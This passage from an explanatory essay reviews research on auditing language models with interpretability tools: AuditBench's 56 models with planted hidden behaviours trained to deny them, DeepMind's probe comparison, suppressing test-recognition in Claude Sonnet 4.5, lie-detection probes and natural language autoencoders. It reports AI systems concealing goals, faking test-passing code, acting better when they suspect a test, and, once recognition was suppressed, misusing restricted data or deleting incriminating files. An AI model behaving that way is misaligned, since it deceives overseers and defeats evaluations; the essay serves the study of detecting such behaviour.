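The interpretability tools seem to have depended on the planted documents too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reran the audit with a tool that describes activations in sentences. They report that, unlike in the earlier work, agents could succeed when the documents were in neither the investigation nor the tool's training data. This implies that the earlier agents needed the documents in one place or the other, and that an autoencoder helped them only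 if it had been trained on the documents.

That would make sense, because the experiments with artificial data showed that autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and without the documents, very few of the activations in an autoencoder's training data would involve reward-model biases. This is a serious problem for premise 3. If an autoencoder needs examples of a flaw to learn a feature for it, somebody must have anticipated the flaw or included the right examples by luck.

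One result, however, shows that a general feature that exists before anyone plants a flaw can respond to that flaw. Anthropic built an open version of the model organism from Llama, and simple black-box methods failed to uncover its objective. But a feature from the base Llama model, related to reinforcement learning, was active when the model exploited the biases. Nobody ran an auditing game on this model, so it isn't known whether an auditor would have noticed the feature or understood why it mattered.

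### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model organism can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method trained them to imitate answers with the confessions edited out, and the harsher one also penalised the original confessions.

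An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model by chat, usually with one extra tool, then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

The three best tools were all black-box, and each takes the model out of its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, the model continues a passage of raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer.

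| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

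Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. White-box tools as a group did somewhat better on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents with the milder concealment. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered the rate on models with the harsher concealment training by between three and four percentage points. Steering towards honesty was harmful because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

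Features helped in one case. On one of the easier models, the chat-only agent found a bias against AI regulation in just one of 16 runs. The agent with an autoencoder found it in eight, because features for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the bias in 15 runs with prefilling and in 15 with text completion, both with a second model writing the prompts, so the features weren't necessary.

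No white-box tool helped to expose the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, which shows a limitation of reading features. The autoencoder tool listed the features active on 50 generic prompts. If none of these prompts suggested that the user worked at Anthropic, the features behind the favouritism would probably not have been active. User sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour had been planted, because the model wrote messages in the voice of users who said they worked at Anthropic.

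The agents caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results and presenting it as a full solution. The autoencoder's output included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might therefore learn more from the same features, but it might also write better prompts without help, so the advantage of black-box tools wouldn't necessarily shrink.

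AuditBench is fairer than the original game in one respect. Its autoencoder, which Goodfire trained for the ordinary version of Llama, hadn't learned from the planted material. An investigator looking for an unknown flaw would be in much the same position. However, the autoencoder may fit the altered models less well than one trained on their own activations.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with plain probes

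The results of auditing games depend on the auditor's skill. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test that doesn't use an auditor. They asked whether features help detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector.

They expected features to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every entry of an activation, so it may learn incidental patterns that accompany harmful prompts in its training data. A probe limited to a few features has less opportunity to do this. If those features are the model's real concepts, they should still identify harmful intent when the wording changes.

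The training set had 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and included new jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters. The activations came from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B.

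The score was the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had expected it to do especially well. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

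They also trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked roughly one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for a probe on the original activations. The autoencoder evidently failed to capture some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in new settings.

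Features were useful for checking the data. In an early version of the dataset, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. That also helped the plain probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. Smith and colleagues add that other researchers had found such shortcuts without autoencoders.

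The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority as part of DeepMind's wider change of strategy. It based the decision on this experiment, on other groups' disappointing results with unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering, and on the fact that the known successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team didn't consider autoencoders useless, but it thought they were unlikely to transform the field and suspected that researchers had invested too much in them.

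### What the comparison tested

Marks, who led the auditing game, replied that the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if an autoencoder broke every activation into concepts people understand and left nothing out, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might still generalise no better than a plain one.

Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind result, answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so performing worse than a plain probe counts against autoencoders whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but he thought a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts or that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept.

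Marks is right about the probes restricted to a few features. A model may well recognise harmful intent by combining hundreds of weak signals, in which case even a perfect list of features wouldn't allow a short explanation. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe on rebuilt activations, which could use everything the autoencoder captured. That probe did worse because the autoencoder failed to capture some of the information.

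Another difficulty with using the experiment to assess premise 3 is that harmful intent is a concept chosen in advance, whereas the argument for features concerned aims that nobody thought to look for. Marks himself attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering such surprises. He expects more of it to come from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, people might worry that a model tells them what they already believe instead of what it believes. An answer that people label correct fits either policy, so their labels can't teach a probe to distinguish the two. Neither DeepMind's experiment nor AuditBench tests whether features could distinguish them.

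Another commenter thought the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A good autoencoder would then find the model's concept and score badly as a result. The commenter suggested that it would count more against autoencoders if their features failed to help predict what the model would do next.

### Flaws that nobody planted

An experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) comes close to that test and uses behaviour that arose on its own. One AI model searched another's transcripts for anything unexpected, such as a strange coding mistake. An agent then edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, a Gemma model got a random-number function wrong, apparently because of the function's misleading parameter names.

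Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 thousands of questions with known answers, each asking whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Sometimes the model saw only the transcript, and sometimes it could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. They chose these tools because each had helped in earlier audits of models with planted flaws. None of the tools made the answers more accurate than reading the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

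The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were generally visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may do better on more sophisticated misconduct, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still regard the tools as a valuable source of evidence about internal states. But tools that had worked on planted flaws did not help with natural ones, which is the most direct evidence that success in auditing games may not carry over.

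Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for features in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied how models changed while learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and compared hypotheses drawn from features with hypotheses from a language model that summarised the transcripts. They then tested whether each hypothesis helped a language model tell early play from late play. This was true of 90% of the hypotheses based on groups of related features, 45% of those based on single features and 21% of those from summaries. However, people who worked on the training rated the summaries' hypotheses highest. The method uses features to find patterns in a large body of text, much as the DeepMind team found its question marks, so the result shows that features can reveal things nobody was looking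 for, but not whether they can reveal an aim that leaves no pattern in the text.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that develops over long and varied training may be spread more widely. Auditors in a game also know there is a flaw to find. Planted flaws may be harder to find in other ways. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while a model that developed a flaw naturally might talk about it when asked.

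The direction of the error matters when using these experiments to bound the probability of a flaw. Suppose again that one model in ten is flawed and that audits never raise a false alarm. At the 58% hit rate of AuditBench's best tool, a model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of being flawed. On the hardest type of model in the suite, the average hit rate across tools was 22%, which leaves a chance of about 8%, only slightly below the 10% chance without an audit. Nobody knows which type real flaws resemble, if any. AuditBench also can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all its models have a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses.

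*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. Anthropic's audit identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared both benign ones. This proves little with so few models, since an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in twenty.

Planted flaws are therefore more useful for exposing weak methods than for certifying strong ones. If a method misses a flaw planted by narrow fine-tuning, without any training in concealment, investigators have little reason to trust it with a subtler one. If it finds the flaw, they learn that the method can work, and they have a hit rate for flaws made that way. They can apply that rate to a new model only if they have some reason to think that its training produces flaws of the same kind.

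## What editing features can confirm

In the auditing game, the researchers switched features on and off to confirm that those features had caused the model to add the chocolate to the omelette recipe. Reading alone couldn't have shown this, because a feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it. Changing the feature while keeping the prompt the same tests whether the feature affects the behaviour, so people who think verification requires reading features often want to be able to edit them too.

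### Adding and removing a direction

To add a direction v to an activation x, researchers compute

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. To remove the direction, they subtract however much of it the activation contains:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

Here v has length 1, and v · x is the score used in the toy case to read a concept back. After the edit, this score is zero for every text. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers often "clamp" a feature instead, which means holding its strength at a chosen value c. If its current strength is z, they add (c − z) times its direction.

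Superposition causes these edits to have side effects. In the toy case, removing the law arrow from a text that is both French and legal turns (0.5, 0.87) into (0.75, 0.43), and the score for "law" drops to zero as intended. But the same edit turns a purely French text, (1, 0), into (0.75, 0.43), so its score for "French" falls from 1 to 0.75 even though it had no legal content to remove. In a real model, any two directions usually overlap much less, but each has many more directions to overlap with.

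In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used edits to test a feature's label. The feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet, was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on other coding mistakes, but not on a misspelling in English prose, which suggested the label "errors in code". When they clamped the feature to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model wrote an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a bug, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. They had chosen the label only by looking at which texts activated the feature, so these edits could easily have proved it wrong.

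The same work led to Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic let the public use for 24 hours in May 2024. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers had clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that this confirms the label only for extreme activity, because by Anthropic's own ratings the median text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* partly answers this objection by saying that the strongest activations influence behaviour most. But an investigator who reads features during ordinary use will often see moderate activity, and an edit at ten times the maximum is weak evidence of what moderate activity means.

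### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The most important edit for verification suppresses a model's representation of being tested. If the model behaves just as well afterwards, its good behaviour may not depend on recognising tests.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Honeypot prompts are invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence before a compliance scan. The model had taken no misaligned action on 100 such prompts, but in more than 80% of them it had remarked that the situation looked like a test.

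Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 14 directions that the researchers thought might represent this recognition. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose four of these features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", because they had become more active on alignment tests over the later stages of training. The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, and reran the tests.

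| Test | Unedited runs that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers applied edits of the same size along ten random features. These edits reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the edits alone didn't cause the misbehaviour.

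They also suppressed the directions during longer audits, in which another model plays out a scenario with Claude. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Claude trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that it was violating the policy. When Claude misbehaved in these audits, it was mostly going along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing misaligned goals unprompted.

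Strong edits also made the model incoherent, so the researchers tuned the strength by hand and excluded garbled transcripts. In one honeypot scenario, the edited model deleted incriminating files without writing any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act. Anthropic thinks the edit may simply have made the model reason less well.

Model organisms can show whether suppression reveals how a model behaves outside tests, because researchers know the answer in advance. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* (2025) that a team trained several models to act differently in evaluation and in deployment. Steering made the models show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise have triggered their evaluation behaviour, and vice versa. This shows that the method can work when a model has been trained to switch between two modes, though a real model may not distinguish tests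 from deployment as clearly.

The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) produces a particular marker more often when a prompt is framed as an evaluation. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Steering the activations had a weaker effect than this black-box method. However, a model that hides its aims might disregard such a sentence, or even treat it as a sign of a test.

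### What a change in behaviour proves

The honeypot result shows that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on representations related to being tested. A perfect record on those prompts therefore overstates how reliably the model would behave in similar situations it took to be real.

The 8–9% figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because it comes from an edited model and from the most effective of the 14 directions. The rate without any recognition could be higher if the edit hid only part of the model's recognition, or lower if the edit damaged the model's judgement. Anthropic points out that the figure is still below the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without editing, but with 100 prompts a gap of two or three cases could easily be chance. The comparison on research sabotage is more convincing, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved there over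 40% of the time.

The edit may also have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that its directions combine recognition with a tendency to behave well, because neither the prompt pairs nor the labels refer to good or bad conduct. But a direction labelled "Fake or suspicious content" might also contribute to the ordinary wariness a model needs when given a dubious instruction. The edited model misbehaved mostly by complying, which fits this explanation as well as Anthropic's.

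Even if the directions represent only recognition of a test, the result doesn't imply that the model was scheming. Anthropic notes that this recognition could simply remind a model of its ethical principles. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), however, reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect a test, because there seem to be no real consequences. Suppressing recognition in such a model would make it look safer.

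Anthropic examined 1,000 honeypot runs from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the features mattered when nobody was editing them. In runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. This is evidence that the features play a part in normal behaviour but explain little of it.

When an edit barely changes behaviour, the result is harder to interpret. Hua reports that when Anthropic repeated the experiment on the later Claude Opus 4.5, suppression made the model mention tests less often but barely affected how often it misbehaved. One explanation is that this model's good behaviour no longer depended on recognising tests. Hua offers a version of this as a guess, because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on honeypot-like prompts. Another explanation is that the edit stopped the model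 from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them.

Hua would be somewhat more confident if Anthropic had reduced the mentions to zero, perhaps by editing several layers at once. A commenter replied that even this might show only that the edit had made the model less willing to say such things. Suppression is meant to lower d, the chance of recognising each test in the earlier arithmetic, but nobody can yet measure by how much. This still matters because Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

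### Edits that work through unused pathways

An edit can also produce the expected behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this with a tiny network. Given an input x, the network computes the internal values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Information about x reaches the output only through h₃, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is always zero.

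Suppose researchers run the network on the inputs 1 and 3, which gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). They then edit the first activation by copying over the second one's value along a single direction, the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. This gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. The edit used a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h₂, which is never active in normal use. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network represents its input along that diagonal.

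Makelov and colleagues found that editing a direction in GPT-2 Small can change its answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to a person the model has to name. The right answer is Mary, and they trained a direction in one layer's neurons to change it to John. Editing along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while replacing the whole layer's activity slightly strengthened that preference. When they took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the edit removed only 13.5%. Such edits aren't always misleading, because the same method found a direction in another part of the network that further experiments confirmed the model does use.

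Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, have since shown that learned directions often change the output more than copying the whole activation does. In one small model reading a film review, copying the whole activation at a certain word moved the model's verdict about 10% as far as swapping the whole review did. A direction trained to change the verdict moved it 86% as far. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, instead of rewarding larger effects. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole activation alongside that of any learned direction.

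This is fairly reassuring about the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because Anthropic didn't train its directions to produce misbehaviour. Under certain conditions, Tanyel and Ayvaz's theory also predicts no excess for directions computed as a difference between averages, which resemble the ones Anthropic computed from prompt pairs. But they tested copying between runs, not steering, so their figures don't apply here. Anthropic also tuned the strength of its edits to make the effects as visible as possible, which creates a milder version of the same problem.

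Researchers disagree about whether an unused pathway is an illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a reply to Makelov and colleagues, according to which such effects can reveal latent causal structure in the network. This matters for alignment because verification has to cover untested situations, and a pathway dormant on every tested input might become active on another. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary inputs can activate these pathways.

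### Locating a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested researchers' expectation that finding where a model stores something would tell them where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had learned. To locate a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they added noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers made "Seattle" likely again.

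Next they edited the weights of a single layer to replace each fact with a false one. If the facts were stored where the first method indicated, edits there should have worked best. At the layer that editors normally use, edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the first method's evidence that the fact was stored there, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. The average edit score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

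Makelov and colleagues later suggested an explanation. They showed that an edit of this kind is roughly equivalent to changing an activation along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer. Developers can also change a model's answer without knowing how the model produced the original one.

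### Steering compared with prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. They combined the three ratings using a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. They also measured how well most of the methods detected each concept in a text, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

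| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The probe's directions were among the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at producing them, which shows why reading can't replace intervention. With every steering method, stronger edits also made the model worse at following instructions.

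Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoder's poor result to bad labels, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches in each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Steering then came close to the LoRA score on several forums but still scored below prompting. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products. Because they selected the best matches, their result shows that some features have the effects you would expect from their labels, but not that a typical labeled feature does.

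AxBench is strong evidence against steering as a way to control a model, but prompting can't replace steering for verification. Asking a model to write about baseball produces text about baseball without testing any claim about the model's features. AxBench also suggests that many feature labels would fail a causal test, so an investigator has to test each label before relying on it.

### Verifying and repairing

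Editing is a useful way to verify what a feature does, but verification doesn't strictly require it. Someone who could prove from the weights that a model has no hidden aim wouldn't need to steer it. In practice nobody can do that, and an edit is often the best available check on a feature's label. But the usefulness of editing gives little support to premise 3, because editing doesn't require a list of features. In Anthropic's audits, the directions that caused several kinds of misbehaviour included an autoencoder feature and a direction computed from a pair of prompts. The list was more distinctive as a way to choose what to investigate, since researchers could use it to see which representations had grown during training.

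Changing a model so that it behaves better is a separate aim. It matters little whether the developer understood the original flaw, as long as the flaw is gone and nothing else has broken. Fine-tuning or a new prompt may fix the flaw better than editing a feature. But the result is a different model, so developers need new evidence about it. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the original mechanism in place.

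Repairing a model by editing its features can also destroy evidence. If a developer permanently removes a "deception" direction from a layer's activations, that direction's score at that layer will be zero on every text, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone.

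## Reading internals without a list of features

Many of the problems with sparse autoencoders come from their list of features, which changes when researchers retrain the autoencoder and tends to leave out rare concepts. Several other white-box methods don't need such a list. If one of them can reveal an aim that nobody anticipated, premise 3 is false, even if features are useful.

### Probes that detect lying

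A probe detects one concept chosen in advance, but a probe for lying could still help uncover aims that nobody anticipated. An investigator could ask a model about its aims and use the probe to check the answers.

In 2025 Apollo Research trained a probe of this kind on activations from prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at AISI and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

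It is also hard to know whether a test model is lying. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or learned to repeat the words automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 of their own, which state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

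Probes did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt told them to. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's type of probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that reads the model's activation as the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies that the reasoning revealed.

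They conclude that probes could plausibly help as one auditing tool among many, which they call the weak hope. The strong hope is that a lie detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They think this is far out of reach for current methods.

Probes may transfer poorly partly because they learn to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated honest from deceptive examples almost perfectly on data like their training data. Most of them also scored above 0.95, on the ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5, on an unfamiliar dataset where the answers were identical and only the system prompt differed. The best probe scored 0.706 on a second unfamiliar dataset, where the answers themselves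 were deceptive. Model size may also matter, since Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on that second dataset with a larger model.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from probes trained on more varied data. The training set had 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. Some of the probes could also combine information from several layers and many tokens. The researchers tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied having a particular goal, which was sometimes its real goal and sometimes one it didn't have. The text alone doesn't show whether a denial is a lie, because models with different goals can give the same denial.

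The most flexible probe scored between 0.90 and nearly 1 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender. It scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths, but 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't believe it had the goal until it saw the example. The probes also recognised false answers from Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects, a flaw that nobody had planted for an experiment. They scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of these models.

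However, a much simpler measure did as well on the hidden goals. After a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median score across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. This measure needs only the model's answer probabilities, not its activations. It may be easier to defeat, because training a model to deny something directly changes those probabilities, but it worked here on models that had already been trained that way.

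A probe can miss the eighth model's goal. When the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials, with 2% false alarms. When the system prompt identifies the user as a free customer, the model behaves normally and gives the same denial, which the probe flagged only 2% of the time. An investigator who tested the model only as a free customer would therefore have found no sign of the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers doesn't "believe" it has the goal.

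The questions in these tests also named the goal. An investigator who didn't know the goal could test a list of candidates. With 500 candidates and the probe's rates for business customers at Bird Labs, the probe would raise about ten false alarms and probably flag the real goal too. That shortlist would be very useful, but only if somebody had thought to include the real goal among the candidates.

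### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with ordinary text, so nobody has to choose a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction loss, here averaged over many activations h and their rebuilt versions ĥ:

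L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

fraction explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always returned the average activation, whatever the text, would score 0. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

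A verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After the warm start, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to more accurate reconstructions. By the end of training, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

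Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. But the warm start also teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude guessed a model would be thinking. The descriptions sound like thoughts partly because of the warm start, so their plausibility is weak evidence that they are right.

Better evidence comes from cases where a description led researchers to something they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one case before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The researchers learned this without having to think of a probe for the user's supposed native language. It led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated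 the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

The reconstructor also allows a causal test. Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference between them. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

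### Unspoken suspicion and a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if a grader judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed it recognized a test.

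The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports shares of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users. As another control, the researchers examined 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

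Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether their measurements moved in the expected direction. Measured awareness rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. They also made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them.

These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages are not calibrated and depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If the grader wrongly found awareness in one description out of a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts at 50 tokens per transcript and about 18% at 200. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it, and even descriptions of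 the activations next to such statements showed no sign of it. A tester therefore can't use the 26% figure as an estimate of d, the chance that a model recognises a test.

In the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the planted documents about reward-model biases. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, even when they couldn't search the training data. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, whatever other interpretability tools they had.

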